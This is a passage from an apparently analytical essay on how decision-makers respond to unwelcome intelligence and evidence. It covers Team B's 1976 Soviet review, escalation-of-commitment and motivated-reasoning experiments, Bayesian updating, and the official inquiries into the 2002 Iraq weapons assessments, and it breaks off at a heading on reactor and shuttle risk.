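Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B. Pipes (1986), in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, recalled asking CIA officials whether his panel should judge between competing views or argue for an alternative. They told him to "make as strong a case as you can" if he disagreed with the official estimate. He took two members from a list the agency gave him and proposed most of the others himself, with the agency's approval. According to the introduction to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the members had been "deliberately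 selected" from experts known to take a more sombre view than the official consensus. They had twelve weeks, and Sherman Kent was among those who briefed them.

Team B concluded that the official estimates suffered from "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. Americans mostly regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and nuclear weapons as a way to deter it. In Team B's view, Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win such a war, were seeking the superiority to do so, and might well expect to be strong enough within ten years to challenge the West's vital interests directly. Team B argued that the official analysts had missed this because they relied on satellites and other technical sources and neglected what Soviet leaders and generals wrote.

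The specific warnings did badly, as Garthoff's review shows.

| Team B's view in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | 235 |
| The SS-16 mobile missile programme would continue apace | No SS-16s deployed |
| The Soviet Union could convert its SS-20s into intercontinental missiles | No conversions |
| The civilian economy was unlikely to hold back strategic forces | Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending, and did not raise it for nine years |

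Some of these are not false forecasts. Saying that the Soviet Union could convert a missile does not mean that it will, and "perhaps 500" is the kind of phrase that Kent wanted to abolish. Still, every error in the table runs in the same direction. Team B also treated missing evidence as a sign of danger. According to Garthoff, American intelligence had learned nothing of a Soviet programme to detect submarines by means other than sound, and Team B found this ominous when it might have been reassured.

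Garthoff had worked on official estimates and arms control, so he is not a disinterested judge, but his figures for bombers and missiles do not depend on his opinions. Estimates of Soviet intentions are harder to check. A 1995 study for the Pentagon, which drew on interviews with former senior Soviet defence officials, concluded that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and underrated Moscow's fear of an American first strike. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) includes one general's recollection that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to press a button during a 1972 exercise, and asked whether it was definitely only an exercise. Retired officials have reasons to remember themselves as defensive, but the interviews still count against Team B's central claim.

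The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) criticised Team B for representing only one segment of opinion, which it thought had predetermined the outcome. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the panel in the same document, answering that this was its purpose. He argued that a review meant to find out why estimates had been too low should ask people who had thought so all along, just as a review in 1962 should have used people who had doubted the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had refused to say which side was right, and that nobody can judge an estimate's quality while ignoring its accuracy. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) maintains that some of the faults Team B identified persist in American assessments.

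Moynihan's point is sound for past errors, since the official analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders would be content with a modest deterrent, and critics were the right people to notice. It is a much weaker defence of the forecasts. By Calvert's logic, the president would have learned a great deal if a panel chosen for its pessimism had found the official estimates too alarming. Because the panel found them too complacent, he could learn very little from its conclusion alone and needed to look at the evidence behind it. Wallop was right that accuracy is the test, but later evidence has gone against the side he was defending.

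### When the roles help

The Senate committee found that the technical discussions with the other two outside teams produced real give-and-take and useful corrections, while the argument about objectives was more heated and settled less. This fits the models, because outsiders can show an analyst an error in a missile-accuracy calculation, but nobody could produce a document that settled what Brezhnev wanted.

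The sides were also badly matched. On 5 November 1976 the CIA sent junior analysts, some barely out of graduate school, to debate generals, senior officials and professors. Pipes describes one analyst sitting speechless with his mouth open after a question from Team B. Pipes calls the choice of speakers unwise, and the Senate committee made the same complaint. George's system would have required somebody to correct the imbalance beforehand, because the outcome of a debate between unequal speakers mostly reflects their rank.

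The committee wanted future panels to be broadly representative. Moynihan replied that anyone who dislikes a panel's findings will call it unrepresentative, and he was probably right. It would have been simpler to appoint a second, equally senior panel with the same access to the data, made up of people known for a milder view of the Soviet Union. Neither panel would then have needed to be balanced, as long as readers knew how each was chosen. People who review an AI developer's risk report should also tell readers who picked them.

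Such a label has to stay attached to the conclusion. Team B stated plainly in its report that its views were not those of the intelligence agencies, but the press got the story through leaks, in a form the committee called garbled and one-sided. A leader who hears an advocate's case without the label, or without the agencies' reply, may mistake it for an ordinary assessment. The same danger arose with the Pentagon's own briefings on Iraq.

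The board had asked for two analyses, but accounts differ on whether it heard two different ones. When both teams presented their findings to the board on 2 December, Pipes listened "with mounting disbelief" as the official team presented an estimate that agreed with his on all essential points. He suspected that Bush had intervened after the November debate. Garthoff thinks that Team B changed little in the official text and that new evidence explains most of the revisions. The Senate committee rejected a newspaper's claim that the estimate had turned "around 180 degrees". If Pipes is right, the board heard the same case twice and could not tell whether the official analysts had been persuaded or overruled.

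## Experiments on decision-makers who already hold a view

If the board that commissioned Team B heard the same case twice, nobody learned how it would have reacted to strong evidence against its view. Experimenters can study such reactions by giving the same evidence to people who hold different views or have different stakes in the answer.

### Staying with a failing choice

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to make investment decisions for an imaginary company. The company had $10 million to put into either its consumer division or its industrial division. Some students made this choice themselves, while others were told that another financial officer had made it. All the students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.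 Staw measured commitment by how much of this money went to the division that had received the first investment.

Students gave a division the most money when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. Staw attributed this to self-justification, in which people put in more money to avoid admitting that their first decision was a mistake. Psychologists call the pattern escalation of commitment, and Brockner (1992) thought it might help explain why a nation persists in a losing war.

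In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 400 adults recruited online. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division chosen the first time.

| Result of the first investment | Chose the division themselves | Inherited the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
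| Bad | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

People again gave more money to a division they had picked themselves. But they gave less after bad results than after good ones, the reverse of what Staw found, and having made the choice themselves had no larger effect after bad results. Those who had picked a failing division gave most of the new money to the other one.

The remaining effect of responsibility need not come from self-justification. People who chose the consumer division presumably thought it was the better one, but many of those who inherited that choice would have picked the other. If everyone shifts $2 million towards the division they prefer, and half of those who inherit a choice disagree with it, the people who chose for themselves will give the chosen division about $2 million more on average, which is roughly the gap in the table.

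Other attempts have had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a register of replications, lists a 2021 study in which 365 people simply invested more in the more promising projects. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, rebuilt the task using methods from experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when they had made the first investment, and when the news meant a financial loss. Dhanda and colleagues also repeated a study about a $10 bet that a bus would soon arrive, but could not reproduce its finding that people persist more with a bet they made themselves.

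*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of many suggested causes of escalation and the competing theories behind them. Money already spent is one of the better-supported causes. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 experiments and found a large effect, which was stronger for IT projects. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* names three more causes: responsibility for the first decision, a liking for the option originally chosen, and greater risk-taking when facing losses. It also notes that hardly any experiments on responsibility have had real consequences for participants.

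Officials also take more risk when outcomes are described as losses. For *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. In one question, staff chose between a safe treatment for an epidemic and a risky one that would save the same number of people on average. The share recommending the risky treatment was 22 percent when the question described lives saved and 65 percent when it described deaths. A leader whose policy is failing sees mostly losses, and may gamble on a recovery for that reason alone.

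People do seem to respond to bad news eventually. In an experiment with 100 business students, McCain (1986) found that participants escalated at first but later withdrew, and that they escalated less when they had other investments to choose from.

### Officials reading figures they dislike

In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) tested 954 Danish city councillors, 39 percent of the country's total. They first asked whether public bodies or private firms should provide public services, a question that divides Danish politicians. Later in the survey, some councillors saw invented figures for two schools. The first had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied (77 percent satisfied), and the second had 47 and 9 (84 percent). The second school did better, but a hasty reader will notice only that the first had more satisfied parents.

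Some councillors saw the schools labelled A and B, and others saw them labelled public and private. Another group answered similar questions about road maintenance. With neutral labels, about three-quarters answered correctly, and their politics made no significant difference. With the public and private labels, between 84 and 98 percent of the councillors whose politics the figures suited best answered correctly, compared with between 38 and 61 percent of those whose politics they suited least.

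In a further experiment, councillors compared two providers of rehabilitation after surgery or injury. They saw one, three or five lines of figures, each for a different condition, and the same provider did better in every line, by about 83 percent to 75. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct answers among the councillors with the strongest views, calculated from Baekgaard and colleagues' published regression.

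| Better provider and councillor's view | One line | Five lines |
|---|---|---|
| Private better, councillor favours private | 77 | 92 |
| Private better, councillor favours public | 49 | 42 |
| Public better, councillor favours public | 85 | 93 |
| Public better, councillor favours private | 46 | 36 |

More evidence widened the gap between councillors who liked the answer and those who disliked it, mainly by helping those who liked it. Those who disliked it did worse with more evidence, but this could be due to chance. The gap widened by a statistically significant amount only when the private provider was better, and it did not widen among members of the public who took the same test. It is therefore fairly safe to say that more evidence did not help the councillors who disliked the answer, but not that it made them do worse.

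The experiment varied the amount of evidence but hardly varied its strength. Each new line repeated the same eight-point difference and gave the councillors more to read, so some may have stopped calculating and relied on the labels. An analyst who answers a sceptical minister by adding four more annexes similarly gives the minister more to read without making the evidence much stronger. The experiment did not test a different kind of evidence, such as a single photograph that rules out the minister's view.

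Banuri and colleagues gave a similar puzzle to the development staff in their study. When the figures were about a skin cream, 65 percent interpreted them correctly, compared with 45 percent when the same figures were about the effect of a minimum wage on the incomes of the poor. The second result is lower than would be expected if everyone had guessed.

Ideology probably explains only part of that drop. Staff with extreme views on inequality were 6 or 7 percentage points less likely to be right about unwelcome figures than staff with neutral views, whereas the overall drop was 20 points. The minimum-wage question was also harder to follow because it described decentralised government, natural barriers and mobile capital. Views on inequality predicted mistakes on the minimum-wage question but not on the skin-cream question, which is better evidence of bias than the overall drop.

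### How far a study should move an official

In these puzzles the figures had one right answer. An official who reads a real study also has to decide how far to trust it over what they already believed. Bayes' rule gives a standard for this when both the official's belief and the study's error follow a bell curve:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

Here *k* is the variance of the official's belief divided by the sum of that variance and the study's variance. For example, an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 5 points, with a standard deviation of 2, and a study finds a rise of only 1 point. If the study's standard error is also 2, *k* is one half and the new estimate should be 3. If the standard error is 4, *k* is one fifth and the new estimate should be 4.2. An official who began with a standard deviation of 0.5 should move only from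 5 to about 4.8 after seeing the study with a standard error of 2.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) compared officials with this standard. They recruited civil servants, aid agency staff and researchers, mostly at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants assigned probabilities to a programme's possible effects, saw results with varying estimates and confidence intervals, and then assigned probabilities again.

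Participants changed their estimates more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to how precise the results were. Vivalt and Coville calculate that these habits could leave someone expecting an effect almost 10 percent larger than Bayes' rule would justify, with a 95 percent range 31 percent too narrow. The civil servants were no more biased than the researchers in how they updated, but they started with higher expectations and more certainty, although they knew less about the programmes. Their certainty matters because a strong prior belief justifies a small change of mind only if it is well founded. Earlier surveys found military officials badly overconfident too.

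These participants had chosen to spend a week learning about evaluation, and only 162 of the 526 eligible people at the workshops completed the survey. Ministers with less interest in evidence might do worse. But officials do act on research when they have no position to defend. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with Brazilian municipalities and found that local leaders would pay to learn research findings. After hearing that reminder letters get people to pay their taxes, some leaders adopted them. Few mayors had probably committed themselves publicly to opposing such letters.

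### Motive, prior belief or audience

An unwelcome assessment may fail to change a minister's decision for three reasons. The minister may not want it to be true and so read it unfairly, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The minister may have strong earlier evidence and rightly give one new report little weight. Or the minister may believe the report but keep the policy because voters or allies would punish a change. Better evidence should eventually persuade a minister who is relying on strong earlier evidence, but it will do little to change the decision of one who already accepts the report and fears the political consequences.

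Most of the experiments above cannot distinguish between these reasons. A Danish councillor who has seen many good private schools might draw on that experience to answer, even though the question was only about the table. Baekgaard and colleagues reply that a strong prior should matter less as evidence accumulates, but its influence did not shrink. This counts against a purely rational explanation, though information overload could have produced the same result.

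Unequal reactions to good and bad news are also weak evidence of motive. Coutts (2017) found them in every context tested, whatever was at stake, and warned against attributing them to motivated bias. Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025), in *How much do we learn?*, separate conservatism, which means changing one's view too little whatever the evidence, from a bias towards evidence that confirms what a person already thinks. Measuring responses to evidence on both sides helps distinguish the two, because a merely conservative minister would be as slow to accept good news as bad.

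Varying the order in which people learn things provides a cleaner test. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which someone receives the same information should not change their final belief. If knowing their side first makes people read the rest less fairly, the order will affect what they end up believing. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested this with real American ballot propositions.

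In the first study, people learned which party's politicians supported a proposition either before or after reading reasons for and against it. An endorsement from their own party had more than twice the influence of a favourable reason, but the order made no difference. People may simply have treated the endorsement as information, assuming that their party usually supports good policies.

In the second study, Little and Nunnari assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12 percent. The extra 5 points are good evidence of motivated reasoning, because both groups had the same information and task. About half of this increase appeared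 while people were still reading, before they wrote their arguments.

This fits the earlier finding that debaters come to believe the side they are assigned. It also suggests that a minister should read an assessment before agreeing to defend a policy in parliament. Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists are most prone to motivated reasoning because they spend so much time arguing, but their participants were not politicians.

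An experimenter can detect pressure from an audience by comparing what people decide in private with what they decide in front of others, and by paying them for accurate private estimates. Such pressure is plausible because persistence earns trust. In preregistered experiments with 3,888 people, observers entrusted 29 percent more money to decision-makers who had stuck with a failing course than to those who had withdrawn. The persistent decision-makers also proved more trustworthy, later returning 15 percent more money. A leader who continues a bad policy may therefore be protecting a useful reputation.

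An audience can also push decision-makers to accept evidence. Dahlmann and Petersen, who both worked on the Danish study, discuss it in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*. They expect sustained and unambiguous evidence to move politicians eventually, because few can deny it for long and remain credible enough to win elections.

### Remedies that experimenters have tried

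Deciding in advance when to stop is a promising way to reduce escalation. Simonson and Staw (1992) cite experiments from 1979 and 1980 in which setting a limit beforehand had this effect. Analysts can help set the limit. McNamara (2002) explains that further spending is rational if continuing has a higher expected return than stopping, leaving aside what has already been spent.

Suppose a ministry has spent $100 million on a radar that needs another $20 million to finish and would be worth $60 million if it worked. The ministry should finish it only if the chance of success is greater than one-third. Agreeing to that threshold before the next trial would commit the minister to stopping if the analysts' estimate then dropped from 60 to 30 percent. Without that agreement, the minister could still justify continuing by calling 30 percent a fair chance.

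The evidence for making people answer for their decisions is weaker. Simonson and Staw reported that this accountability reduced escalation, but FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists a 2021 replication that failed, first with a close copy of the original study and then with a stronger version.

Organisations can also give the later decision to someone who did not make the first one. *Vicarious Entrapment* cites three studies in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*, by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, found conditional support for the idea in a working organisation. A replication published in 2022 had mixed results. If people stay with a course mainly because they preferred it from the start, a successor with the same preferences will stay with it too.

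Changing how results are displayed may be enough to make readers who overlook precision take it into account. Vivalt and Coville's participants followed Bayes' rule more closely when they saw a study's sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval. Adding the range that contained the middle half of the probability also made them respond more to new results. In an intelligence assessment, the nearest equivalent to a sample size might be the number of independent sources, but these experiments didn't test that.

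Banuri and colleagues had 81 British aid officials at a retreat answer the minimum-wage puzzle, first alone and then in pairs. Accuracy rose by 12 percent with discussion, though some of that gain may have come from seeing the question twice. Discussion did not reduce the effect of describing an epidemic in deaths instead of lives saved, perhaps because that question has no right answer for one partner to point out.

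Bias may be harder to reduce in elected politicians than in officials. In *Motivated Reasoning and Policy Information*, Christensen and Moynihan found that politicians were more resistant than the general public to attempts to reduce their bias.

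## Official inquiries: the Iraq weapons assessments of 2002

In October 2002, a week before the US Congress voted on whether to authorise a war with Iraq, the CIA published a white paper on Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The intelligence agencies had just finished a secret National Intelligence Estimate on the same subject, which members of Congress could also read. After the invasion of March 2003, American search teams found no large stockpiles of these weapons and no active programmes to make them. Several official inquiries then examined how the agencies had gone wrong.

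The inquiries could compare successive versions of the same judgement, written by real analysts for leaders about to make a decision. But the investigators already knew that the judgements were wrong, and they often had only officials' accounts of why a sentence had changed.

Work on the white paper began before work on the Estimate, although the paper looked like a summary of it. According to the *Case Study* in the presidential Robb-Silberman Commission's 2005 report, the White House asked for a public paper in May 2002. Prados (2008) published most of a July draft in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*. Senator Richard Durbin requested the Estimate only on 9 September, and gave the agencies three weeks. The National Intelligence Council, which prepares such estimates, would normally have written the secret Estimate first and drawn the public paper from it. Instead it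 worked on both papers at once and tried to make them agree.

### Three versions of the same judgements

The secret Estimate was about 90 pages long, almost twice the usual length, and opened with a few pages of key judgements. The table compares the body of the Estimate with the CIA's *Key Judgments* (2002) and with the opening summary of the CIA's white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002).

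| | Body of the Estimate | Its key judgements | White paper's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | The agencies "know even less" about its status than before the 1991 Gulf War | Iraq is rebuilding it "in the view of most agencies"; the State Department's dissent follows | "Most analysts assess" that Iraq is rebuilding it |
| Biological programme | Iraq has probably renovated a vaccine plant, but the agencies cannot tell whether research on weapons agents has resumed | "We judge that all key aspects", including research, are active | "All key aspects", including research, are active |
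| Chemical stockpile | Up to 500 tons, without making clear that this rests mainly on gaps in Iraq's accounts | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 tons and possibly 500 | "Probably" a "few hundred metric tons" |

The nuclear caveat came on page 13, after the agencies had twice stated that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. The biological caveat was reported in a Vice News article that Artepolítica reposted. It may apply only to the one plant, in which case it does not contradict the key judgement, but anyone who read only the summary would have missed it. Mother Jones (2015) found other warnings throughout the full text, such as "credible evidence is limited".

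Perhaps few politicians read beyond the summary. *It was produced in a hurry* (2015), an internet forum thread, quotes a press report that no more than six senators did. This is third-hand evidence, but the commission also thought the Estimate's length encouraged people to rely on the key judgements.

The white paper then removed "we judge" or "we assess" from five findings, as the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) showed. For example, where the classified version had "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating" biological agents, the white paper had only "Iraq has some". In Sherman Kent's terms, this made an inference look like an observation. But the classified version did not always qualify its judgments either. Its second sentence stated that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons".

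### Whether the changes were stylistic

Officials told the staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that they had removed these words "purely for stylistic reasons". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, which reported on the committee's 2004 findings, the officials explained that references to "we" seemed out of place in a white paper that would represent the whole government.

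This may well have been their motive, but they could have removed "we" without removing the doubt, as they did elsewhere in the same summary. In the secret text, "we assess" introduced the judgment that Iraq possessed chemical fillings for missile warheads, which became "probably possess" in the public one. Likewise, "we assess that Saddam does not yet have nuclear weapons" became "Saddam probably does not yet have" them, which made Iraq sound more dangerous than it would have if the doubt had been removed.

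Style also cannot explain why the white paper omitted the admission that the agencies had "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile. The paper gave the range of 100 to 500 tons in its later discussion, but its summary gave only "a few hundred". Someone also added that Iraq could deliver biological agents "potentially against the US Homeland". When the committee's staff asked George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, and Stuart Cohen, who had overseen the Estimate, neither knew who was responsible for these words.

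Not all the changes made Iraq look more dangerous, although Senator John D. Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said they did. The Carnegie Endowment's comparison shows that the white paper also left out alarming claims, such as that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents and had added much of its chemical stockpile in the past year. Officials may have cut some of these to protect sources. The changes in how certain the agencies sounded were more one-sided.

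### What happened to the dissents

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed with the main nuclear judgement, and its reasons appeared at length in the secret key judgements. INR thought that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them, but it did not see "a compelling case" that Iraq had restarted a comprehensive programme. It refused to predict when Iraq might have a bomb.

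Much of the dispute concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. INR thought they were more likely for artillery rockets, and cited Department of Energy experts who considered them poorly suited to centrifuges. The white paper said only that "some believe" the tubes were for conventional weapons. Readers could not tell that "some" included the Department of Energy, which had the most expertise on the question.

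The Air Force's intelligence director had also dissented, on Iraq's drones. Most agencies thought Iraq probably intended one new model to deliver biological agents. The director thought its small size strongly suggested reconnaissance, though it could also carry such agents. The Air Force was mainly responsible for analysing this technology, but the white paper mentioned only what "most analysts believe". President George W. Bush cited the drones as a terrorist threat in a televised speech that October.

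The phrase "most agencies" also hid the fact that the agencies agreed for incompatible reasons. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency needed the aluminium tubes as evidence to conclude that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but thought that Iraq's other activities were enough to support the conclusion. A reader who accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and the CIA's view of the other evidence would have concluded that the case was unproven.

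### The missing confidence levels

The Estimate also listed confidence levels for selected judgements, but the white paper left out the list. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces it. The agencies had low confidence in their ability to assess when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons, whether he would secretly attack the United States, and whether, in desperation, he would share weapons with al-Qaeda.

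It also left out the judgements these levels applied to. The agencies thought Iraq was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for now, for fear of giving Washington a stronger reason to go to war, but would probably attempt them if it feared an attack that threatened the regime's survival. These judgements were at least as important as the size of the stockpile to a member of Congress deciding whether to authorise an invasion.

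The list was badly designed because it assigned one confidence level to several claims at once. One "high confidence" entry covered Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, although INR disputed the nuclear part and only the missile part turned out to be largely right. A "moderate confidence" entry combined the claim that Iraq had no nuclear weapon with the claim that it was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. Restoring the list would have given the public more information, but readers still could not have told which claims within each entry were strong and which were weak.

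### The president's daily brief

Long before the Estimate appeared, senior officials had been reading about Iraq's weapons in the short articles of the President's Daily Brief. The Robb-Silberman Commission examined a limited selection of these articles and found the same faults as in the Estimate, but more severe. The articles often gave no sign of the uncertainty behind their judgements, and their titles were sometimes more alarming than the text. Some attributed a claim to several sources when it depended very heavily on one.

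Repetition made this worse, because reports that arrive day after day look like new evidence even if they all come from the same person. Analysts often answered readers' questions with further articles, which added to the effect. One official with a strong interest in Iraq could therefore prompt many articles that made the subject look more urgent to everyone else.

The commission called the daily products "more alarmist and less nuanced" than the Estimate, though not "markedly different" in content, in a passage of its report that the American Presidency Project reproduces. It thought that leaders who had read the daily products for months may have believed the Estimate's confidence levels were higher than the agencies intended. The commission did not test this, but earlier experiments found that people confuse confidence with likelihood.

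### The full Estimate was also wrong

The white paper's main error was also in the full Estimate, so restoring every caveat would not have corrected it. In the Estimate, the agencies expressed "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. INR's published dissent concerned the nuclear programme. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center thought that the chemical stockpile was still between 10 and 100 tons, lower than the Estimate's figure, but did not record a formal dissent. Investigators found no substantial stockpile, so even the Center's figure was too high.

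The most important caveats were ones that the agencies had never written. Their biological judgement relied mainly on one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, whom a foreign intelligence service would not let the Americans question directly. He was the source of almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001, and the agencies' language grew firmer:

- In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it.
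- In October 2001 a CIA centre judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents.
- In September 2002 Tenet told senators that "we know" Iraq had developed mobile production units.
- In October 2002 the Estimate's authors had "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons.

Curveball had invented his story. Three other people seemed to support it, with one report each. One later withdrew his account. American officials had declared another a fabricator in May 2002, but the Defense Department had not recalled his report, so analysts still used it in the Estimate. Curveball's claims also influenced the chemical judgement, because analysts based one assessment on another. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme until the biological reports "pushed" them back.

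Some analysts also took a worst-case approach because American troops might soon face these weapons. They built this caution into the estimate of what Iraq had without telling readers. In contrast, CIA counterterrorism analysts clearly labelled their paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda as an aggressive attempt to find connections.

New doubts often failed to reach the people using the claims. In October 2002 INR warned other agencies that documents about an Iraqi uranium purchase in Niger might be fake. In January 2003 the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked what evidence other than the tubes pointed to a nuclear programme. CIA analysts replied with a paper that cited Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from several African countries and did not mention INR's warning. The International Atomic Energy Agency later examined the documents and immediately recognised them as forgeries.

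The commission thought it reasonable for analysts to suspect that Iraq had kept weapons, given its past use of them and its deception of inspectors. It criticized them for turning that suspicion into a presumption and then demanding proof that Iraq was innocent. It concluded that they could have been "less wrong" and much more open about what they did not know. With that openness, analysts might still have called hidden weapons likely in the 2002 Estimate, but with low confidence and an explanation of how much that judgment depended on Curveball and old accounts.

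### The British dossier

The British government published its own dossier on 24 September 2002. Lord Butler's committee examined it in the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004). According to RFE/RL (2004), the review found that the dossier omitted important warnings about the limits of the intelligence and may have led readers to think there was "fuller and firmer intelligence" than there was. PBS (2004) adds that Prime Minister Tony Blair may have reinforced this impression by calling the intelligence "extensive, detailed and authoritative" in Parliament.

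The dossier's best-known claim was that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The Acronym Institute explains that this referred only to battlefield chemical and biological weapons, which the dossier did not make clear. A reader could easily have thought the claim meant long-range missiles. The intelligence service that had supplied the underlying report later doubted it.

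Brian Jones, who led the chemical, biological and nuclear specialists in defence intelligence, had raised concerns about the 45-minute claim and the chemical weapons claims. The Independent reported that his superiors did not follow up his concerns. They also agreed to a request from MI6, the foreign intelligence service, not to show his team a new report. They were therefore asking the team to trust evidence it could not examine, much of which MI6 later withdrew.

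Butler concluded that the dossier's judgements went to the "outer limits" of the intelligence but not beyond them. Individual sentences could therefore be defensible even though the document as a whole gave readers too firm an impression. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into the war was more severe, finding in 2016 that the government had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty. Blair had written in the dossier's foreword that the intelligence established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Chilcot said that the Joint Intelligence Committee, which had produced the dossier, should have told Blair that the intelligence did not establish this.

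### The Pentagon's briefings on al-Qaeda

In the summer of 2002, staff working for Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, reviewed intelligence on Iraq and al-Qaeda and concluded that the agencies had underrated the relationship. They briefed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, then Tenet in August and White House officials in September. The White House briefing included a slide criticising how the agencies assessed the evidence. The staff had left this slide out when they briefed Tenet, so the agencies had no chance to answer the criticism there, and White House officials heard it without a reply.

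The Defense Department's Inspector General reported on these briefings in 2007. He found them inappropriate, though not illegal or unauthorised, because he considered them intelligence assessments and they did not clearly show where they departed from the agencies' consensus. Feith objected that his staff had been criticising intelligence, as policy officials should, not producing it.

Feith was right that officials may challenge analysts, and the Robb-Silberman Commission said the same, but his defence does not explain why Tenet and the White House saw different slides. Team B had at least stated in its report that it did not speak for the intelligence agencies. A former State Department official told Arms Control Today that the briefings' conclusions were more alarmist than the agencies' but that he was unsure how much they had influenced policymakers.

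The CIA's public statements also needed careful reading. *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet* cited "solid reporting of senior level contacts" between Iraq and al-Qaeda over a decade. Contacts do not necessarily mean an alliance, but a reader looking for one could easily infer it from that phrase. A 2008 Senate committee report concluded that intelligence did not support the administration's claims of an alliance.

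### Whether political pressure changed the judgements

The Robb-Silberman Commission found no evidence of politicisation (shaping analysis or its presentation to suit a policy). Every analyst it interviewed denied changing a judgement under pressure, and many said they could not see how they could have reached a different conclusion. The CIA's ombudsman for politicisation had found the same through confidential interviews. Chilcot's inquiry also found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the text of the British dossier.

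The commission described a climate that discouraged doubt. Some CIA weapons analysts said managers rewarded work that fitted the consensus. An Energy Department analyst said the department "did not want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. But the problem was apparently not specific to Iraq. In a 2004 survey, 17 percent of analysts at the CIA's weapons centre said some managers made it hard to publish opposing views, compared with 23 percent across the CIA's analytical directorate.

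Paul Pillar, a former national intelligence officer whom Prados quotes, was not surprised by the commission's finding. He thought analysts would be reluctant to admit that politics had shaped their papers, and that successful politicisation is nearly always subtle. Interviews are poor evidence against such influence because analysts may not notice it. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) calls it indirect politicisation, in which officials signal the answers they want and reward people who supply them.

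Prados argues that the CIA censored itself to avoid attacks from the administration, and points to Vice President Dick Cheney's persistent questioning and nearly a dozen visits to the agency's headquarters. The commission considered hard questioning legitimate, even from officials who disliked an answer or wanted support for a policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) thought that the shift between earlier assessments and the Estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

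Prados has stronger evidence about the white paper. According to his comparison of the July draft with the published version, every change added or sharpened a charge against Iraq, and the changes closely followed comments from Feith's office. This is compatible with the commission's finding, which concerned analytical judgements. Officials could have shaped the public paper to support a policy without anyone pressing analysts to change a conclusion in the Estimate.

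The Senate committee's 2008 report examined leaders' public statements. According to Prados, it found that most of their claims about weapons were consistent with the intelligence but expressed more certainty than it justified and left out disagreements among experts. Republican members objected that the committee had compared the statements only with finished reports, although leaders had seen more, and that it had not examined similar statements by Democrats. The second objection is a fair criticism of the committee's choice of speakers, but it does not make the administration's statements more accurate.

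The agencies were already raising their estimates of Iraq's biological weapons in 2000, before Bush took office, so pressure from his administration cannot explain how that error began. Pressure also did not always work. Cheney and the Pentagon pressed hard on Iraq's links to al-Qaeda, but a review on the CIA's website calls the agencies' work on that subject perceptive, while calling their weapons analysis "seriously flawed." On weapons, the analysts already believed much of what the administration wanted to hear, so they had less reason to resist pressure, and officials had little reason to question them.

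## Official inquiries: reactor and space shuttle risk

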